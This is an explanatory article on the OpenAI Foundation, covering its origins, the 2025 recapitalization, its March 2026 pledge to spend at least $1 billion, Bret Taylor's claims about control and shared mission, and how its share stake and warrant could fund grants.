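# The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge and OpenAI's nonprofit mission

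## What is the OpenAI Foundation, and where did it come from?

The OpenAI Foundation is a US nonprofit that formally controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation began in 2015 as a research laboratory called OpenAI, with no products and no shareholders. It took its present name in October 2025, when the business it controls became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The Foundation also received about 26 percent of the company's shares at that time, then worth roughly $130 billion on paper. In March 2026 it announced that it expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year. How to judge that sum depends a good deal on OpenAI's original purpose, which its founders put in writing.

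### The mission, in 2015 and now

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would develop digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by ..." (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted researchers to be free of financial obligations so that they could concentrate on doing good. They also thought that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

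Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs. They and other donors, including Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI (2024) later put the cash it received at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts from several cloud providers.

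The Foundation and the company now share a shorter mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines it a little more strictly, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, and that the word had appeared in every previous tax filing. Alnoor Ebrahim had made the comparison behind such reports in an article on the website of The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The core of the story is right. US charities are asked to describe their mission in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. For 2023, OpenAI wrote of building AI that "safely benefits humanity".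 For 2024 it gave only the short modern sentence, in a return that Altman signed on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the company's reorganization.

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission texts from 2016 to 2024 and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in the return for 2022, so the word appeared in two returns. Every return before 2024 did mention "safe AI technology", which OpenAI at first wanted to help the world build and from 2021 meant to develop and deploy itself.

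The short sentence is not new either. OpenAI (2019) used it, and added that OpenAI would pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 adopted this wording five years after OpenAI had used it in public, but left out the part about safety. Further down, the return still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", so the missing adverb is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about safety in 2025. The same edit also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which seems more significant. OpenAI had kept that phrase in its returns through 2023, four years after it took on investors.

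### The capped-profit years

OpenAI turned to investors because donations could not pay for the computers it needed. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the most capable AI systems would need ever more computing power, and they estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. That March they created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with what they called a capped-profit structure.

Investors and employees could earn a capped return from the subsidiary, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. It also expected, if it succeeded, to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. If that had happened, the nonprofit would have ended up with most of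 the money.

The nonprofit's board also kept control of the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

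Most of the staff moved to the subsidiary, which soon had about 100 employees, and the nonprofit went nearly dormant. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports, from tax returns, that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The one exception in the following years was 2020, when expenses rose to about $13 million, according to the data site Siviq, and $10.25 million of that went to grants. Expenses fell to $1.4 million in 2021, according to Intellispect, another data site.

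Donations to the nonprofit and grants from it were lowest in 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows that the nonprofit took in $1,611 in contributions and gave away $363,333 in 2022. In 2023 it received about $5 million and granted $2.6 million. In 2024 it received $4,433 and granted $7.6 million, mostly out of savings. It had one employee that year and ended the year with $14.7 million in assets.

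Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told Beaty that the tax forms were a poor way to judge how far OpenAI was serving its charitable purpose. The research continued after 2019, but in a subsidiary whose spending does not appear among the nonprofit's own expenses. In its 2024 return, OpenAI counted the free release of an AI model, o1-mini, among the nonprofit's accomplishments, reasoning that the nonprofit controlled the business that had made it. The nonprofit could fairly be called "dormant" as an employer and grantmaker, but its board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

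### From Altman's firing to the recapitalization

In November 2023 the board used that power to fire Altman, but he returned within days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, parts of the board had questioned his leadership and his influence over company decisions. The board's membership changed afterwards, and the technology executive Bret Taylor became its chair. The episode showed investors that a charity's board could remove the head of the business without asking them, but could not necessarily enforce the decision.

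OpenAI then began to consider other structures, including ones that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. In a plan published on 27 December 2024, OpenAI argued that it would have to raise more capital than it had ever imagined, that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests. Under the plan, the business would have become a public benefit corporation that ran and controlled itself. The nonprofit would have lost its say over how OpenAI built AI, but it would have received shares that made it much richer. It would have hired its own leadership and staff and done charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

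The new legal form would not have made up for that loss. The law requires directors of a public benefit corporation only to "balance" its purpose with profit, not to put the purpose first, according to a Reuters report in The News International. The 2019 agreements were stricter because they ranked the Charter above investors' returns.

More than 60 organizations, including nonprofits, civil-rights groups and labor advocates, eventually joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that opposed the plan and wanted charitable assets to stay in charitable use. Musk, a former donor who had become a competitor, had already sued. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, were examining the plan and had the power to challenge it.

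On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and the limits on investors' returns would still be removed. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did with many strong AGI companies.

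Meanwhile, in April 2025, OpenAI convened a Nonprofit Commission of outsiders to advise it on what its nonprofit should do with the wealth coming to it. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, led the commission. The other members were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, Monica Lozano, Jack Oliver and Robert Ross, people with experience in community work, publishing, philanthropy and politics rather than in AI. Over three months they consulted more than 500 people and 100 organizations, many of them in California. Zingale told Newsday that the members decided early on not to have contact with Altman, to stay independent, though they did talk to OpenAI's senior engineers.

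The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) delivered its report in July, with ten nonbinding recommendations. It said AI was "too consequential to be governed by private interests", so the nonprofit needed a board whose highest loyalty was to the public mission, and the for-profit business should guarantee the nonprofit's funding. The commission also asked for a fair valuation of any assets that went to the nonprofit, which bears on the later dispute over the size of the nonprofit's shareholding.

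Most of the rest was about how to give money away. The members wanted an emergency fund for community groups that had lost their support, long-term grants for local organizing and education about AI, and term limits for the staff who choose the grants. They also wanted a written rule that a human would always lead the nonprofit. They suggested that someone independent publish a report card a year later on how well OpenAI and its competitors were keeping their promises.

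AI safety is less prominent in the report than OpenAI's history might suggest. The members urged the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and for outside groups to test AI systems for weaknesses. But that advice is one of ten "strategic priorities" earlier in the text, and none of the ten final recommendations is mainly about safety. In its reply, published on 17 July (OpenAI, 2025), the board thanked the members warmly but did not commit OpenAI to any specific proposal.

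The reorganization closed on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general, who attached conditions to it. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called it a recapitalization, in which the owners of a business exchange one kind of claim on it for another without selling the business. OpenAI's other owners gave up their capped rights to its profit and received ordinary stock, which has no cap on earnings. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profit above the caps and also received a fixed number of shares.

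The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ten months later, it owned stock worth around $130 billion.

OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, a name that can mislead. US tax law divides charities into private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, and public charities. A private foundation has to spend about 5 percent of its assets each year, while a public charity has no such minimum. Some commentators assumed after October that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity.

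### Who owns the company and who controls it

Control of OpenAI has been separate from ownership since then. OpenAI's *Our structure* shows that at the closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company and Microsoft, its largest outside backer, held roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a claim to more shares if the share price rises far enough over 15 years.

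The Foundation controls the company through voting and governance rights that no other shareholder has. It appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time. It could not outvote the other owners with its 26 percent of ordinary votes alone. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices and can stop the release of a model.

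The two boards have largely the same members. After the recapitalization, the Foundation had eight directors, including Taylor, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who had already been on the nonprofit's board in 2019. All of them except Zico Kolter also took seats on the company's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI committed to moving a second director to the same position within a year.

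## What did the Foundation promise in March 2026, and how did Bret Taylor explain its role?

On 24 March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, the Foundation announced how it would begin to use its new wealth in a short note from Bret Taylor. Taylor was once co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and now runs the AI startup Sierra, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). He also chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI, so he speaks for both when he describes how they fit together.

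### The wording of the pledge

In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. He added that this total included early spending toward the $25 billion the Foundation had promised in October 2025.

The word "expects" makes the $1 billion a forecast. Taylor named no recipients who could claim the money and set out no consequence if the Foundation spent less. Journalists reported the forecast as a pledge, as in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* (2026). In a recruitment notice that August, the OpenAI Foundation called the $1 billion a "goal" and said it was well on its way to reaching it.

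Most of the billion dollars announced in 2015 never arrived in cash, which is some reason to be picky about this. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2015 money had to come from outside donors, while the Foundation already owns shares worth far more than it said it would spend.

The word "invest" in the pledge could cover grants, programs that the Foundation runs itself, or even stakes in companies. The Foundation said that the money would be distributed through external grants and programs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026), so "invest" most likely means grants.

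That still leaves open when a grant counts. If the board approved a three-year, $30 million grant in February 2027 and paid the first $10 million at once, Taylor's wording would let the Foundation count either figure. By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments but had paid out only several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on a New York Times story. With more than three months left, it had met its target only if unpaid commitments count.

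The pledge covers the year ending 24 March 2027. Bloomberg Law and The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* both wrote "this year", which would move the deadline almost three months earlier, to the end of 2026. The Next Web also described the Foundation as becoming a philanthropy that spends $1 billion every year. Taylor wrote that the Foundation was ramping up quickly, which hints at larger sums later, but he gave no figure for any year after the first.

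The $25 billion commitment is older and looser. On the day of the recapitalization, Taylor wrote that the Foundation would initially focus on a commitment of that size in two areas. The first was health and curing diseases, starting with open health datasets and money for scientists. The second was what he called technical solutions to AI resilience. He compared this to cybersecurity because the internet had needed a whole industry to protect power grids, hospitals and banks, and he thought AI would need something similar.

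At the time, $25 billion was about a fifth of what the Foundation's shares were worth. Taylor didn't say in October or March when it would be spent. If the Foundation spent $1 billion a year on disease and resilience, it would reach $25 billion in about 2051. The two promises overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. Money for Alzheimer's research counts toward both, while spending on retraining workers seems to count only toward the $1 billion.

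Taylor did not explain how the Foundation would divide the money among its programs. It could spend $970 million on life sciences and $10 million on each of the other three areas and still reach the $1 billion total. He also did not explain where the cash would come from, beyond writing that the recapitalization had opened the way to "significant resources". Nearly all of these were shares in an unlisted company, which laboratories could not use to pay their staff.

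Still, the pledge meant multiplying the Foundation's giving by at least 24 in little more than a year. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, 凤凰网 reported.

### The four areas

Taylor gave the most detail about life sciences, where he listed three initial projects. The Alzheimer's project would pay research institutions to use AI to trace the chain of biological events that leads to the disease and to look for biomarkers, which are measurable signs, such as a protein in the blood, that can reveal an illness or show whether a drug is working. The institutions would also use AI to try to match treatments to individual patients, possibly including drugs that US regulators have already approved for other conditions.

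Another project, Public Data for Health, would help researchers build large, open datasets and help the owners of closed datasets open them where appropriate. Taylor reasoned that shared data lay behind many of medicine's biggest advances, and that AI could not contribute much without it. The remaining project, the least developed of the three, concerned diseases that kill or disable many people but attract little funding. It would start with a workshop where AI researchers and disease specialists could look for opportunities.

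Altman gave a broader reason for starting with medicine. In a post about the pledge, which Business Today quoted, he wrote that new science such as cures for diseases was "perhaps the most important way" to improve quality of life in the long term.

The section on jobs and economic impact was much less detailed. The Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners, economists, policymakers and others about how AI will change work, and it intended to spend substantial money on the best ideas. Taylor named no project or head for this area, but promised more within weeks. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to economic work that spring. The Foundation left jobs out when it restated the pledge in August, and did not include the subject among the three priority programs on its home page that autumn. Given the $250 million, these omissions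 probably reflect how the Foundation organizes its programs more than a loss of interest.

AI resilience is the Foundation's name for work that prepares society for harms from more capable AI. Taylor again listed three places to start:

- Children and young people. The Foundation would fund research on how AI affects them and on which safeguards work.
- Biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous outbreaks. The Foundation would support better ways to detect, prevent and contain them, whether they arise naturally or with the help of AI.
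- AI model safety. The Foundation would pay for independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing safety problems or catching them early.

This program is wider than the one Taylor sketched in October, when he emphasized practical technical solutions. A study of how chatbots affect teenagers would not have fitted easily into that description. Cybersecurity, his main comparison in October, was not on the March list, but by June the program was preparing grants for it again.

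Model safety, the item closest to OpenAI's original concern, is one of three topics within one of the four areas in the March note, and it has no budget of its own. This does not prove that the Foundation will neglect model safety, but the note does not indicate whether it will receive $5 million or $500 million.

Taylor did not address a possible conflict of interest in the independent testing. OpenAI's shares pay for the tests, and OpenAI makes some of the most important models to be tested. The work would be independent in a useful sense only if a grantee could publish damaging results about OpenAI's models without risking its next grant.

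The community programs grew out of the $50 million People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI opened to applications in September 2025. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) described the fund's three subjects as public understanding of AI, community innovation and economic opportunity. By March 2026 the Foundation had announced $40.5 million of this money and was about to name the last recipients. Taylor credited the Nonprofit Commission with the idea and wrote that local groups were well placed to help because people already trusted them. He promised to continue such work but gave no amount.

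### The people who would spend the money

In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee. Taylor introduced five senior staff in his note, and the board was still looking for an executive director.

Jacob Trefethen became head of life sciences and curing diseases. He came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants for science and health. The work he supported there included a vaccine against strep A, screening for sickle-cell disease and omega-3 for malnourished children, according to Inside Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. The Next Web found the appointment notable because people in that movement had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI.

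Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, moved from the company to head AI resilience at the Foundation. Altman wrote that Zaremba had many ideas about "a new kind of AI safety", that the world needed to include resilience in how it thinks about safety, and that no company could deal with the new threats from AI alone. Zaremba made a similar point in June: "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe." He has urged rival AI companies to test each other's models.

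There is a good case for this approach. A company can make its own models refuse to help design a virus, but it cannot do much about a competitor's model or give a city better equipment for spotting an outbreak. But resilience shifts attention to what everyone else should do, so it is reasonable to add it to careful development but not to use it as a replacement.

Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, was to join the Foundation in mid-April as head of AI for civil society and philanthropy. She had earlier worked at the Pentagon, the National Security Council, SpaceX and Facebook. Her job was to help nonprofits use AI, mainly by providing tools and training. This could benefit the nonprofits and also win customers for OpenAI, an overlap Taylor did not discuss.

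Robert Kaiden became chief financial officer after holding senior positions at the accounting firm Deloitte, Twitter and the travel company Inspirato. Jeff Arnold, the new director of operations, was an early OpenAI employee who had held leadership roles at Oracle and Dropbox.

Three of these five people had worked at OpenAI, and Taylor described only Trefethen as having a background in large-scale grantmaking. The executive director's post was still vacant in late June. In August the OpenAI Foundation was recruiting for more than 20 positions, including a head of grant operations to build the systems for giving away money on this scale. The Foundation had announced the $1 billion before it had much of the staff needed to spend it well. That may be forgivable in a new organization, but it adds to the doubt about how carefully it chose the figure.

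### Taylor's case for the Foundation

Taylor has explained the Foundation's purpose in three written statements, published in September 2025, October 2025 and March 2026, and in testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California. OpenAI called him as its first witness. He testified before the jury as chair of both boards, as Wang reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

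Taylor's testimony provides limited evidence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers restricted questions about the recapitalization because it took place after Musk had sued, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. She also barred most questions to Taylor about the attorneys general's role. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on what Taylor said about the Foundation.

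Taylor claims that the nonprofit controls the company, that the two share a mission, that the company's success enriches the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit both spreads AI's benefits and prepares for its harms. These four claims need different kinds of evidence, and some are much easier to support than others.

### Control of the company

In September 2025, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the attorneys general, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit would hold the authority to guide OpenAI's future. In October he wrote that it remained in control. He told the jury the same in May, even though the Foundation owned slightly less of the company than Microsoft did, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026).

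This can be true in law only because the Foundation alone can appoint and replace the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, traces this power to a special Class N share, which would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake.

The claim is true in practice only if the directors are also willing to use these powers when doing so would cost the company money. This is harder to show because nearly all of them sit on both boards. Taylor testified that Zico Kolter was the exception because he chairs the safety committee, which only the nonprofit's board needs. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, asked reporters whether the nonprofit really controlled the business or the business controlled the nonprofit.

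Taylor gave the jury one example of the nonprofit's board making a large decision. In February 2025, a group of investors led by xAI, Musk's AI company, formally offered to take over the nonprofit. Taylor said the offer surprised him because it seemed to contradict the spirit of Musk's own lawsuit, according to Hairsine (2026) in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. The board refused because it did not think one person should control the mission, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. This shows that the board could turn away a rich buyer, but not that it would overrule OpenAI's own management.

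Taylor has also claimed that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the AI industry. He did not compare OpenAI's governance with that of its competitors, which he would need to do to support the claim.

In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it was a separate corporation from the company and "operates independently". A parent can be legally separate from a company it controls. But independence in the ordinary sense would require some distance between the people in charge, and the same person chairs both boards.

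### One mission for two organizations

Taylor testified that the nonprofit and the company still have the same mission. "Our mission is still front-and-center," he told the court. He is correct about the mission's wording, and OpenAI also says the two organizations share a mission.

In October, however, Taylor had made the stronger claim that giving the company the Foundation's mission "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". That could be true only if the two never conflicted, or if someone reliably chose the mission whenever they did. They could conflict over a new model that would earn a great deal but is not yet safe to release. The Foundation has a committee that can stop a release for this reason, and it would hardly need one if the mission and commercial success always advanced together.

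His September statement was more modest and easier to check. He wrote that the company's charter and governance would require the mission to guide decisions about safety. Checking this would require reading the charter and looking at how the company made particular decisions.

Taylor also testified that the new structure helped the mission because the company could now attract a broad range of investment, which "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission over time". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, supported part of this argument the same day. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he told the court, as Courthouse News reported.

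Taylor's argument also depends on two premises, that OpenAI has to build leading AI systems itself to fulfil its mission and that the investors' money does not change what it builds or how quickly. Sutskever's remark about computers is not relevant to either premise.

The shared mission can also make it easy to overlook how different the company's and the Foundation's jobs now are. The company builds AI, while the Foundation makes grants and appoints the company's directors. Toberoff complained that the original nonprofit was supposed to develop safe AGI, and that the Foundation does not develop AGI. Taylor's implicit answer is that the mission needs more than one kind of work. He wrote in his March note that building powerful systems was "only a part" of it.

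### The company's success and the charity's wealth

In September and October 2025, Taylor argued that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can give away. Altman repeated this argument at the trial, saying he hoped that as OpenAI did well, "the nonprofit will do even better", Hairsine reported.

The stake's growth on paper had so far supported Taylor. It had risen from $130 billion to nearly $200 billion by the time of the trial, according to testimony that Luciano-Adams cited. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, told the jury that the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In an exchange reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested that OpenAI could have relied on donations, and pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion.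 Altman replied that he did not believe philanthropy could have brought $200 billion into a nonprofit.

But a rise in the value of the Foundation's stake does not fund anything until the Foundation sells shares and gives the proceeds away. To do that, it needs buyers and a share price that holds up. It could not count on profits in the meantime, because OpenAI had never made any. Taylor told the jury that the company was "decidedly not profitable". According to Lopatto, he also testified that the recapitalization had allowed the Foundation to do more because it could now sell its shares to finance work such as Alzheimer's research.

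Ordinary shares alone don't account for Altman's "even better," because they gain value at the same rate for every shareholder. The Foundation would gain faster than the others only if its claim to more shares paid off.

Taylor also made an argument about timing, writing in October that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the capped-profit structure, most of the nonprofit's money would have come only after investors had earned their very large returns. If advanced AI is going to be dangerous, money to prepare for it is worth much more before it arrives than after, so the new arrangement is better in this respect. The same reasoning favors spending quickly, which makes the lack of a schedule for the $25 billion harder to understand.

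This argument is in some tension with the claim about control. Nearly everything the Foundation owns is stock in the company it is supposed to restrain. If it stopped the release of a profitable model, it would probably reduce its wealth and therefore its future grants. A director could sincerely but wrongly conclude that losing those grants would do more harm than releasing the model. Taylor presents the link between the company's success and the charity's wealth only as a benefit.

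### Spreading benefits and preparing for harms

In March, Taylor said the Foundation should help people use AI to solve hard problems and improve their lives, and should work with others to prepare society for the difficulties that AI brings. The Foundation's home page later carried a shorter version of the same idea.

The life sciences program is the clearest example of spreading benefits. Judging it requires estimating what would have happened without the grants. Governments and drug companies already spend heavily on Alzheimer's disease, so another grant might speed up a discovery or might pay for work that someone else would have funded. Grants for open datasets and neglected diseases seem more likely to support work that otherwise wouldn't happen, because companies have less reason to fund it.

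The Foundation's plan to prepare for harms is harder to assess. The preparations would have to be in place before the harms arrive and address the dangers that matter most, including any from OpenAI's own models. Taylor wrote that the Foundation would begin where concerns were "already apparent". That makes sense for protecting children who use chatbots today, but it could leave out dangers that nobody has seen yet.

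His March note also does not mention the Foundation's power over the company. In September and October 2025, when OpenAI needed to reassure the attorneys general and the public about the recapitalization, Taylor's main argument was the nonprofit's authority. Five months later, he described the Foundation almost entirely as a grantmaker. That focus is natural in an announcement about grants, and he discussed control again at the trial. But the Foundation influences how OpenAI builds AI most directly through its power to choose the company's directors and stop a release, and another charity with a billion dollars could not take over that work.

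## How does a 26 percent stake turn into grant money?

The recapitalization made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, but almost all of its wealth is tied to shares in a company that isn't publicly traded. To pay for grants, it has to turn some of those shares into cash or find cash elsewhere.

### What the Foundation owns

Most of the Foundation's wealth is ordinary shares in the company, the same type that Microsoft, the staff and other investors hold. It also has share rights, a contract that could bring it more shares in 2040. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the conditions OpenAI accepted, confirms that the Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from separate Class N shares.

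Shares in an unlisted company have no daily price, so people usually value the company from its latest deal. Fortune reported in August 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer. The price valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which would make a 26 percent stake worth $130 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) valued Microsoft's roughly 27 percent at $135 billion, which also implies a total of about $500 billion.

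The Foundation's 26 percent stake was valued at about $130 billion in October 2025, a figure often mistaken for the value of the whole company. In that month's announcement, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit held "equity in the for-profit currently valued at approximately $130 billion", which could be read as describing either the equity or the for-profit. If the whole company had been worth $130 billion, the stake would have been worth about $34 billion.

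The $130 billion figure is also uncertain, because it is a paper value based on the price in a planned staff share sale that covered only about 1.2 percent of the company. Fortune noted that SoftBank was leading a separate $40 billion funding round at a valuation of $300 billion. At that valuation, the Foundation's 26 percent would have been worth $78 billion.

### The share rights

OpenAI calls the share rights a warrant, which is a contractual right to buy shares at a price set in advance. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the company's share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". The 15 years end in October 2040 if counted from the recapitalization. The price would have to grow by an average of about 16.6 percent a year to rise tenfold by then.

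The Foundation gets more shares the further the share price is above the warrant's set price when the warrant expires. In an invented example, a share cost $1 at the start and the warrant lets the Foundation buy 100 shares at $10 each. If a share is worth $9 in 2040, the warrant is worthless. At $12, the Foundation could pay $1,000 for shares worth $1,200, and its $200 gain would equal about 17 shares. At $20, it would gain $1,000, or 50 shares.

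*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Without that number, outsiders can't work out what it would pay. The group also described the test as a tenfold rise within 15 years, while OpenAI's explanation refers to the price at expiration. Under OpenAI's wording, if the price reached 12 times its starting level by 2035 but fell to 8 times that level by 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing from the warrant.

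The share rights can't help fund the pledge, because by the time they paid anything, the Foundation would already have plenty of money. Its original shares would be worth more than $1.3 trillion if it had kept them all.

Not For Private Gain was more concerned with incentives. It argued that the tenfold target gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The warrant's long term weakens this argument, because a delay of a few months in 2027 may have little effect on the share price in 2040. But a warrant also rewards risk-taking, because its holder gains from a large success and loses no more from a collapse than from a mediocre result. That is an awkward incentive for a charity that is supposed to restrain a risky technology.

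### What the holding has been worth

The best figures come from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained and reported on in December 2026. The filing covers the Foundation's finances on 31 December 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total of about $167 billion into about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in share rights.

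Based on the filing, the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to the Times report excerpted by Slashdot. It had more net assets than Harvard University or the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente, and more assets than the largest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation. The Times added that the value had almost certainly risen during 2026.

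A large funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026 raised the value of the Foundation's stake to over $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*.

| Date | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About $130 billion | Ordinary shares only |
| 31 December 2025 | About $167 billion | $140.2 billion in shares plus $26.8 billion in share rights |
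| February 2026 | Over $180 billion | The stake, by OpenAI's own estimate |
| May 2026 | Nearly $200 billion | The stake, according to trial testimony |
| December 2026 | No published figure | OpenAI was still seeking investors for a new funding round |

Most of the $37 billion difference between the first two rows comes from the share rights, which the October figure left out. The shares alone rose by about $10 billion, or 8 percent, in two months. The $26.8 billion value of the share rights is less certain than the $140.2 billion value of the shares, because it depends on a guess at the chance of a tenfold rise over 15 years.

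### Why the percentage falls while the value rises

The company raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors. The Foundation keeps the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller percentage of the total. This dilution is why the Foundation's stake is no longer worth 26 percent of the company's latest valuation.

OpenAI completed its largest funding round by far in the spring of 2026. It raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That valuation includes the new money, without which the company was worth $730 billion, the same figure a source had given in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026).

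To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that the company had 730 shares before the round, each worth $1 billion, and that the Foundation still owned 26 percent of them:

- The Foundation owns 189.8 shares, worth $189.8 billion.
- The company creates 122 new shares and sells them for $1 billion each, which brings the total to 852.
- The Foundation still owns 189.8 shares, still worth $189.8 billion, but these are now 22.3 percent of the company.

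The round therefore did not reduce the paper value of the Foundation's stake. The stake had gained about $60 billion since October because investors were paying 46 percent more for each share. Multiplying 26 percent by $852 billion gives about $222 billion, which is $32 billion too high.

The result, about $190 billion, fits reasonably well with OpenAI's "over $180 billion" and the "nearly $200 billion" cited at the trial. The true percentage may be a little different, because the company could have issued other shares between October and the spring, for instance to staff. Also, $35 billion of the money Amazon agreed to invest depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI issues those shares only when the money arrives, the Foundation's stake would be about 23.2 percent until then.

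Dilution also raises the company value needed to meet the target for the share rights. With the number of shares in October 2025, a tenfold rise in the share price would have meant a company worth $5 trillion. With the extra shares from the 2026 round, it would mean about $5.8 trillion.

By December 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a higher valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The Foundation's shares would be worth roughly $275 billion at that valuation, but OpenAI had not completed the round, so the valuation was still only a target.

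### Why shares are not cash

To raise cash by selling shares that aren't listed on a stock exchange, an owner has to find a buyer, agree on a price and often get the company's consent.

The size of the sale matters too. At the spring 2026 price, the Foundation could have raised $1 billion by selling about one in every 190 of its shares. Buyers for that amount almost certainly exist, since the staff sale planned in 2025 was six times as large. Raising the full $25 billion commitment would have meant selling about 13 percent of the Foundation's shares. Selling the whole stake would have required buyers with $190 billion, far more than OpenAI raised in its record round. The paper value is therefore a fair guide to what the Foundation could raise for the pledge, but a much less reliable guide to its wealth as a whole.

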